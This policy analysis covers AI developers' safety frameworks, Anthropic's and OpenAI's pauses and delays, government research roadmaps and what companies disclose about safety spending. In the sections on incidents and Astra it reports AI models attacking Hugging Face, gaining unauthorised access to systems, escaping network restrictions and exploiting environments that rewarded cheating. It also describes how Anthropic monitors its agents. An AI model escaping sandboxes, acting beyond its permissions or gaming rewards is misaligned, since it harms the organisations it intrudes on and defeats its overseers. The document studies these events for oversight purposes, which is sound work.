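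Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul promise, so it can't have prompted all of these documents. But METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies, so the promise may well have prompted some of the later ones. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

METR compared the 12 policies on nine elements:

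| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a deployed model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When or how often to run tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

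All 12 companies explained how they would change their policies, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. In Seoul, every signatory had committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. A comparison of METR's lists shows that only six of the original 16 signatories had published conditions for stopping both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR's nine elements do not include a budget or a staffing level.

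### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its earlier policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It removed this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives as its main reason that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but wanted to prepare for it.

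Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

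Some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security against theft by states is now among the recommendations. The company still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It would also delay to match its competitors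 if all those at the frontier could show strong safety measures.

The new policy added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and other safety work, and Anthropic grades its own progress. In each Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

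The roadmap may lead to some spending, but Anthropic chooses the goals. One of the first was to launch ambitious research projects on security. By 2 April, less than six weeks later, Anthropic had launched them and replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Launching a project is much easier than finishing it, so the new goals are a better measure of the company's effort.

### Whether the pledge was ever a constraint

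Critics object that a promise doesn't bind a company if the company can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats Anthropic's revision as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. A 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

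The timing supports the critics. One threshold in the old policy was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under the old policy, crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had identified and mitigated the risks of a misaligned model. But it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

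Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They point out that the old pledge always had an escape clause. In the 2023 version the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also credit the new policy with removing a bad incentive, because Anthropic would have had a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold if admitting it meant stopping.

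The old policy seems to have constrained Anthropic while compliance was affordable, since the company built the ASL-3 safeguards. If breaking or rewriting a framework would cost a company $500 million in lost trust, the company would probably spend $100 million on a safeguard to comply, but not $5 billion. Voluntary frameworks are therefore least able to secure the most expensive safeguards, which companies are also least likely to buy for other reasons.

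Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. This would connect the framework directly to a budget and would be fairly cheap to keep. Anthropic could still revise the minimum, but outsiders could compare the new figure with the old one.

### A delay that a framework required

Developers delayed several models in 2026, and OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a delay caused by a framework. The company's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general instruction.

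On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework required the slowdown.

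The possible Critical rating also led OpenAI to extend its new monitoring requirement to all of Astra's work with tools. The requirement already covered training and tests in which OpenAI's most capable models used tools. Wider monitoring uses more compute, so the threshold led to a measurable increase in safety spending.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and a member of its technical staff told a conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" in the same week as the announcement. The White House was also working on a process for evaluating models before release, and OpenAI told officials about the delay. But neither the attack nor the White House process explains why the company applied the extra monitoring to Astra in particular, since that model had not taken part in the attack.

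By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the earlier model tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided that Astra had passed.

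Eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company described this as a broader approach that would build on the existing rules. The revision could make the rules stricter, but it also shows that a company may reopen a rule soon after first applying it.

The framework continued to affect releases. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI offered only vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which was also rated Critical and is designed to find security flaws. The restriction may have made little difference to OpenAI, because security professionals were the intended customers.

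### Delays after incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The company's August account gives both the attack and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down, but *Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to the attack. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into more secure computing environments first, while many other projects waited. This probably increased safety's share of active research, at least for a few weeks.

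Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect and block escape attempts. It stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models after Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic justified these steps by the incidents and the security weaknesses they had exposed, and did not cite a threshold in its policy.

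Before the August pauses, Anthropic's largest reported transfer of staff that year was the reassignment of about 150 product engineers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions it alongside the pauses, but Anthropic dates it to early April. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer, before the incidents became public. The company had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-funded thieves. This also gave it a commercial reason to pay for the work.

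In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It had found that some environments rewarded cheating and that it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and returned them to use only after repairs. This work served both safety and ordinary quality control, since a model that learns to cheat is a worse product.

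OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when a model in training got round its network restrictions and reached the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough to continue work on a model. The company says these safety cases slow its releases.

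Eight days after that incident, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The concerns were about the model itself, but OpenAI was already under scrutiny for what its other models had done.

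Incidents may have more influence than frameworks because an incident settles whether a danger is real. Anthropic's staff could debate for months whether a model had reached a biological threshold, but nobody could dispute that Claude had entered other organisations' systems. However, a pause after an incident comes too late to prevent that harm, and some of the dangers in the frameworks, such as help with a biological weapon, are too serious to discover that way.

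### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed its next model on 30 November. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei acknowledged that setbacks in launching models had led to costly delays.

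Outside pressure probably contributed to the delay. Nolan notes that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies. The company had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier and had signed the White House accord in September. Amodei was also campaigning for laws that would slow the whole industry, and his case is more convincing if his own company has accepted a delay. He might have delayed training even without this pressure.

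The Responsible Scaling Policy does not seem to have required the delay. Anthropic's promise to wait when it is clearly ahead would hardly apply if its American rivals are as close behind as Amodei says. Version 3.1 said in April that the company could pause whenever it thought it appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

Nine months after giving up its pledge to delay models, Anthropic delayed one by six weeks, which suggests that a company doesn't need a pledge to accept a short delay. Six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause while competitors continue, the scenario that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That condition leaves the decision with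 the company and gives outsiders no threshold to check it against.

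## Government research roadmaps and the speed of AI progress

Under safety frameworks, each developer decides what research its safeguards need. A government that publishes a roadmap makes part of that decision for the whole field, and hopes that companies, universities and charities will fund work on the problems it lists.

Companies and researchers may follow a government roadmap for practical reasons. People who have read the same plan can expect one another to work towards it, and suppliers and researchers learn what others will need from them. A government's priorities also suggest where public grants will go and which rules may follow. If a government announces that it is writing standards for monitoring AI systems, a developer might build monitoring tools early because it expects to need them anyway.

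### How the chip industry followed a plan

The best-known technology roadmap comes from the semiconductor industry. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, brought together engineers from companies, universities and government laboratories to write a national plan. Groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the last edition appeared in 2016. The engineers set target sizes for the parts of a chip for each of the next 15 or so years, and marked in red the sizes that nobody yet knew how to manufacture.

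To shrink its transistors, a chip maker needs a machine that prints finer patterns, a light-sensitive coating that can hold those patterns, cleaner silicon wafers, and instruments that can detect smaller defects. It buys these from different companies, and the new printing machine is nearly useless until the coating is ready.

Suppose a new machine costs its maker $100 million to develop and brings in $300 million if everything else it needs is ready in time, but nothing if anything is missing. If it needs only the coating, the maker should go ahead when it thinks the chance that the coating will be ready is more than one in three. If it needs products from five other suppliers, each with the same independent chance of being ready, that chance must be at least 80.3 percent.

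A shared date raises those chances. A supplier that believes the others are aiming for 1998 has good reason to aim for 1998 too, which makes the others' belief in the date more accurate. Nobody has to enforce the plan, because a supplier that ignores it mostly hurts itself. It may finish early with a product nobody can use yet, or late, when the chip makers have already bought from a competitor. There are two equilibria, one where everyone invests and one where nobody does, and the roadmap helped companies settle on the first, which is better for them.

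Competition also led chip makers in the late 1990s to try to beat the roadmap's published dates, and the engineers brought the targets forward in later editions. The US government helped too, by paying about $100 million a year into Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers, from the late 1980s until the mid-1990s. It is hard to say how much of the progress the roadmap itself caused, since the industry had been shrinking transistors at a fairly steady pace since the 1960s.

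Safety research brings less of this mutual benefit. One chip supplier's investment made the others' investments more valuable, but when one AI developer publishes safety research, its rivals can use it instead of doing their own.

Some safety work is more like chip making, in that one side's spending is worth more if the other side spends too. An outside auditor can check how a developer monitors its models only if the developer keeps records that the auditor's tools can read. A start-up that sells monitoring software needs developers to let it connect to their systems, and academics need access to recent models. A roadmap therefore has a better chance of moving private money into this kind of work than into research that any one company could do by itself and everyone could copy.

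### Britain's research agenda

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models and funds research on making them safe. The government released the institute's research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), three months after announcing that it would rename what was then the AI Safety Institute. AISI calls the agenda a "snapshot in time" of its priorities and hopes it will encourage other research bodies to work on the same problems, attract funding to the field and help AISI find collaborators. The agenda does not set spending amounts or deadlines for developers.

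AISI also says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. This secrecy is reasonable for research on biological weapons or hacking, but it makes the agenda less useful as a roadmap because people can't prepare to meet needs they don't know about.

The day after the agenda came out, AISI described a more detailed method that its alignment team uses to tell outsiders what it needs. The team takes a promising approach to alignment and sketches the safety case for a system built that way. It then looks for gaps in the argument and tries to turn each one into a well-defined problem in an existing academic field. For instance, a mathematician who knows little about training chatbots might be able to prove whether a weak judge can pick the honest side in a debate between two stronger AI systems.

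### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, which funds independent researchers to work on these problems. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the two questions the fund covers: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

The project started with more than £15 million and had £27 million by the time AISI announced the first grants in February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects, about 7 percent of the applications. One grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who will study how rules and incentives could help keep AI systems under control. The number of applications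 suggests that many researchers, including some from outside the field, were willing to work on AISI's questions if someone paid them.

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the fund's first backers, and Microsoft and OpenAI joined later. AISI gives a figure for only one of these contributions, OpenAI's £5.6 million. That is about a fifth of the whole fund and nearly half of the £12 million that AISI added with its new partners. At the average grant of roughly £450,000, OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects.

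OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why the company gave the money to outsiders. Developers are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but they have no particular advantage in more theoretical work. OpenAI also wants people to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods fail. It says it has no influence over which projects AISI picks, and that its grant lets the fund support more proposals that experts have already vetted. AISI had made giving easy, because a company could pay for good projects without running its own competition.

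The Alignment Project is one of the clearer cases of a government plan bringing developers' money into safety research. But OpenAI might have given the £5.6 million ($7.5 million) to other safety researchers if the fund had not existed, so the grant doesn't show that OpenAI's total safety spending rose. The grant is also small for a frontier developer. It would have covered less than four hours of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026.

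AISI's own follow-through was weaker. When it announced the grants, it promised to open the next round of applications in the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The page gives no reason. A researcher who had spent the spring preparing a proposal would have lost time by trusting the announcement, and might pay less attention to the next one.

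### More public money, and credits from developers

On 24 October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This was part of a package for AI security worth more than £415 million, with much of the rest going to defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind.

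OpenAI and Anthropic will support the biological part of that package, which includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million in model credits and access. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* adds that Google DeepMind will provide expertise and research support. At its full nominal value, the OpenAI and Anthropic contribution is more than 35 times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project.

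The credits probably cost the companies much less than £200 million. A credit lets the lab use a model without paying the normal price, so if running the model costs half of what customers pay, £200 million of credits would cost the two companies £100 million. The final amount could also be lower, because £200 million is the maximum. Only part of the contribution would count as AI safety spending, since some uses, such as tracking a new virus with Claude, make the country safer but don't improve the safety of Claude itself.

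Britain gave its clearest signal about future rules on 30 November, when Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants developers to report incidents quickly and have independent experts check how they manage risks. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham hopes the G20 will agree a compact on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027.

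A developer that expects these standards to become compulsory has a reason to start spending now. But Britain has raised such expectations before. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, note in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier development. It had not yet done so when they wrote, so a company that invested early because of that promise would have prepared for a law that did not yet exist.

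### Singapore's consensus and Washington's plans

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out in the same month as AISI's agenda. More than a hundred people, including staff from leading developers, had met in Singapore with the government's support. The Consensus divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. It also identifies areas where rivals could work together because everyone would benefit from the results.

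The participants did not rank the research directions or attach a budget, and they set no spending targets or deadlines for developers. Almost any safety project a company already has will appear somewhere on the unranked list, so the company can support the consensus without changing its plans. The developers mainly contributed their employees' time and their prestige, which may have helped researchers in rival countries agree on a common vocabulary.

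The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The plan set no budget for this research and did not ask developers to match it.

The federal body that tests frontier models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has had trouble since then. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its assessments. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, so at least one developer apparently sees some value in a stronger government tester.

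President Trump has also asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks, and his Super Intelligence Force was still working on recommendations in October. Scott Kupor, the force's vice chair, said developers must test their products before release and tell the government when problems arise, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The force was considering how officials could independently verify companies' claims. Kupor did not mention a spending level.

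The same administration has asked companies to pay for other things. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a voluntary pledge to cover the cost of power generation and infrastructure for their data centres instead of passing it on to consumers, as MeriTalk also reports. They promised to pay for a category of costs, whatever the total. A similar pledge for safety might have each developer pay for independent testing of every frontier model it trains. Spending would then rise with the number of models, and nobody would need to agree on what percentage of a budget should go to safety.

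None of these British, Singaporean or American plans sets a figure for developers' safety spending. The 20 percent target came from OpenAI, and the one-third target came from Bengio and his colleagues.

### A survey of what to put first

A government could start ranking its research priorities by asking researchers. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Only 53 did so. About half of those who described their background worked in universities, and most of the others worked in industry or non-profit organisations.

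The researchers chose the categories they knew best and rated areas within them for importance and tractability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien's team ranked the areas by multiplying their two average scores, so the highest possible result was 25.

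| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
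| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The exact ranking of the areas means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had chosen 4, the area would have dropped from first to third. The results for monitoring agents and finding hidden abilities are based on more people's ratings, so a funder might reasonably trust them more. The team also invited people because they had published on these subjects, and because the survey was anonymous, the team could not check whether they favoured their own work.

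In general, the respondents preferred tests, monitoring and forecasting to theory about how machine learning works. They also rated several kinds of security as important but hard to improve with $10 million. Controlling access to models, for example, scored 4.75 for importance and only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed to pay for large, long programmes of this sort.

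This preference for practical work seems to conflict with the Alignment Project, which has funded a lot of theory. Some of the difference comes from the survey's definition of tractability as progress within two years, since a proof that takes five years scores badly by that measure. Public funders also have reason to support work that developers neglect, even if it isn't at the top of a general ranking. Sometimes neglected work also ranks well. The survey gave a high rating to research that finds models' hidden abilities, which a developer has less reason to pay for because it may gain from understating what its model can do.

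O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments that don't want to pay for all the research themselves list the gaps as official priorities. They expect this to encourage companies, universities and charities to invest. They would also like governments to put specific research commitments into broader agreements with industry, offer tax incentives, and give academics cheaper access to computing power and models.

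This advice is the team's own, since the survey asked respondents to rate research areas, not ways of steering money. The team gives no example of a company that spent more because its government published a list. Compliance would be easier to check if research were written into broader agreements, as the team also suggests. If the White House accord had committed each signatory to fund two of the survey's top areas, outsiders could at least ask which two it had chosen.

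### How quickly a plan goes out of date

The survey also shows how hard it is to keep such a list current. O'Brien's team began consulting experts in late October 2024, closed the survey in March 2025 and published the results in May. By then, new problems had emerged with reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a question before answering. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January had drawn attention to these models while the survey was still open. Respondents also named 16 research directions missing from the original list.

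AI progress can be measured by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for it. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year plan. Models that could do one-hour tasks when officials wrote the plan would be replaced by models that could do 64-hour tasks by the end, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. If the length doubles every eight months, models would reach only eight-hour tasks, about one working day.

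| Length of plan | Growth if task length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 64 times |
| 4 years | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The figures suggest that a test built around one-hour tasks will no longer distinguish between strong models well before a two-year plan ends. Even with the figures in the eight-month column, a four-year plan has the same problem. A model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous, though, and safety methods may improve in the meantime.

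Within months, AISI had to revise its estimate of how fast AI was progressing. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time for performance in some areas at eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that a doubling time it tracks had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also just become the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Once models can complete a simulation, testers need a harder one to measure further improvement.

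An official who used the eight-month doubling time to plan in December 2025 would have expected task length to grow eightfold in two years. If the true doubling time was four months, task length would grow 64-fold, and the official would have been badly wrong despite using the best public estimate from a well-funded government institute.

Funding is also slow. Seven months passed between the launch of the Alignment Project and the announcement of its first grants. With a four-month doubling time, task length would have more than tripled before the researchers learned whether they had funding. Burnham acknowledged a similar problem with diplomacy when he said the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI had told him there was no reliable evidence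 that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

In *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, Gil and Selman (2019) presented research priorities up to 2039, drawn from workshops across the American research community. They called for sustained federal investment, including research centres with ten years of funding. ChatGPT was released about three years later and changed what most people expected of the field.

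Some parts of their plan have lasted better than others. They recommended training more researchers and giving universities access to shared data, software and computing, and O'Brien's team was still asking for much the same things in 2025. A government can plan that kind of support years ahead because people will need it whatever the next model can do, but it is much less likely to choose the right test for a model that doesn't exist yet.

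### Revising the plan or tying it to capabilities

The obvious remedy is to revise the plan more often. The chip engineers wrote a new edition every two years, with smaller updates in between. To stay within one doubling of task length, officials would need a new edition every four months. O'Brien's team took about seven months to produce its first survey, so at that pace it would have to start each edition before finishing the last. The team has suggested a survey that stays open and updates continuously. That would be quicker, but getting busy experts to answer would probably still be difficult.

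Frequent changes to a roadmap also discourage the long-term investments it is partly meant to encourage. A chip supplier would not spend $100 million on a machine if it thought the industry might drop the target in four months. Similarly, a university won't hire a professor to work on a priority that may be dropped before the professor starts. It makes sense to revise tests and thresholds often but keep commitments on funding, staff and computing access fixed for several years.

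The other remedy is to tie deadlines to AI capabilities instead of dates. A government could ask for a safeguard to be ready before any model can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, instead of by June 2028. If progress speeds up, the deadline moves forward too. Developers already use capability triggers in their safety frameworks, mostly to determine when they must apply a safeguard. A research roadmap needs earlier triggers because someone has to invent the safeguard first.

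Suppose the safeguard takes 18 months to develop and must be ready when models can do 40-hour tasks. If task length doubles every eight months, researchers need to begin when models can do tasks of about 8.4 hours. If it doubles every four months, they need to begin at less than two hours. If the government assumes eight months and plans to start work at 8.4 hours, but the doubling time is actually four months, models will reach 40 hours after only nine months, when the researchers are halfway through.

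So a capability trigger still depends on a forecast, which is one argument for the area that came first in the survey. A cautious government could set its trigger for the fastest pace it considers plausible. If progress turned out to be slower, it would have paid for some research earlier than necessary.

Someone also has to recognise when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found ambiguity in its own thresholds, which would be a bigger problem for a government that had to rely on the company's results. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* relays the argument that the US government will depend on developers' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent leader would find such assessments difficult. AISI has a better chance because it has several times the money and early access to many models.

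Deadlines still work well for steps that don't depend on what models can do, such as a company hiring an auditor or a government opening a grant round, and anyone can see whether they were met. Capability triggers suit research on safeguards that become necessary only when models reach a certain level of ability, provided that the government has paid for the tests and the researchers before a model reaches that level.

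## What companies disclose about safety spending, and how outsiders rate them

A government that sets a target or publishes a research plan can't tell whether safety spending changed unless it knows what developers spend, which they rarely publish. In September 2026 Anthropic released a figure for the share of its research compute that went to safety, but it covered one week and left out salaries. Outsiders comparing companies mostly count research papers or staff, or grade published policies, all of which can change while the budget stays the same.

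### One week in July

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12 percent. The 6 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a 17 September post about how much of its research AI now does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

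These percentages have different bases. If AI-driven research used 25 of every 100 units of research compute, 3 of those 25 would go to safety. The other 3 units of safety work would be spread over the remaining 75, a share of 4 percent. The gap may exist because the biggest training runs use enormous numbers of chips but need relatively little work from AI agents, so excluding those runs would make safety a larger share of the rest.

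Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. This overstates the share, because the percentages apply only to compute used for research, training and internal use. Those uses took roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so the 6 percent figure is equivalent to about 4 percent of the total. The estimate also covers only monitoring, which is one kind of safety work.

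In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. These figures don't include the cost of the monitoring. If monitoring counts towards the safety share, that share could rise because the company runs more agents, even if it does no more alignment research.

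Anthropic calls both percentages conservative and warns that compute is an imperfect measure of investment, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips (Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). A researcher who spends a month studying how a small model represents lies uses almost no compute but still draws a salary. The 6 percent could therefore understate the share of Anthropic's whole research budget that goes to safety.

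A single week is also a weak basis for judging a company. If a large training run started that week, the safety share would fall even if the safety teams' work hadn't changed. Anthropic intends to publish its measurements regularly, which should help more than a very precise figure for one week. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these numbers, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

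### A rough figure in dollars

Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $360 million.

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The percentage comes from a week in July, after the period that the dollar figure covers. The $5.93 billion is an outside estimate of a minimum, and it includes internal uses of Claude that may have nothing to do with AI research. The calculation also omits salaries and any safety work that Anthropic did not count. The true figure could plausibly be $200 million or $700 million.

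Even so, the estimate suggests that Anthropic's spending on safety compute rose. Its research compute cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025. To have spent $360 million on safety compute then, Anthropic would have needed to give safety about 30 percent of its research compute, which seems unlikely.

The share could have fallen at the same time. If safety received 15 percent in the first half of 2025, Anthropic would have spent about $180 million on it, and by 2026 that spending would have doubled while the share dropped to 6 percent. Someone worried about whether safety research was keeping up with capability research would call that a decline, though someone counting experiments might call it progress. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened without the 2025 share, and growth in the company's total compute would explain much of the increase in dollars either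 way.

Anthropic's 6 percent is also far below the third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for, though their target covers salaries and ethical use too. Including salaries would have to raise Anthropic's share a great deal to bring it near a third.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research, according to Wang and Soni (2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The company called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and told investors that the returns on them were unclear. It also said it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI. These statements could all be true, but investors could not judge the last one without knowing how much Anthropic spent on safety.

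The draft explains why safety spending is hard to protect. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic also tells investors that new models drive its revenue and that frequent, overlapping releases are part of staying at the frontier.

Money was probably less scarce than staff or compute. Mowshowitz notes from the public filing that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The estimated $360 million is less than 0.3 percent of that total. Much of the cash is already committed to suppliers, but Anthropic could still double its safety payroll if it could find the people. Compute is also scarce, since customers already want more than the company has.

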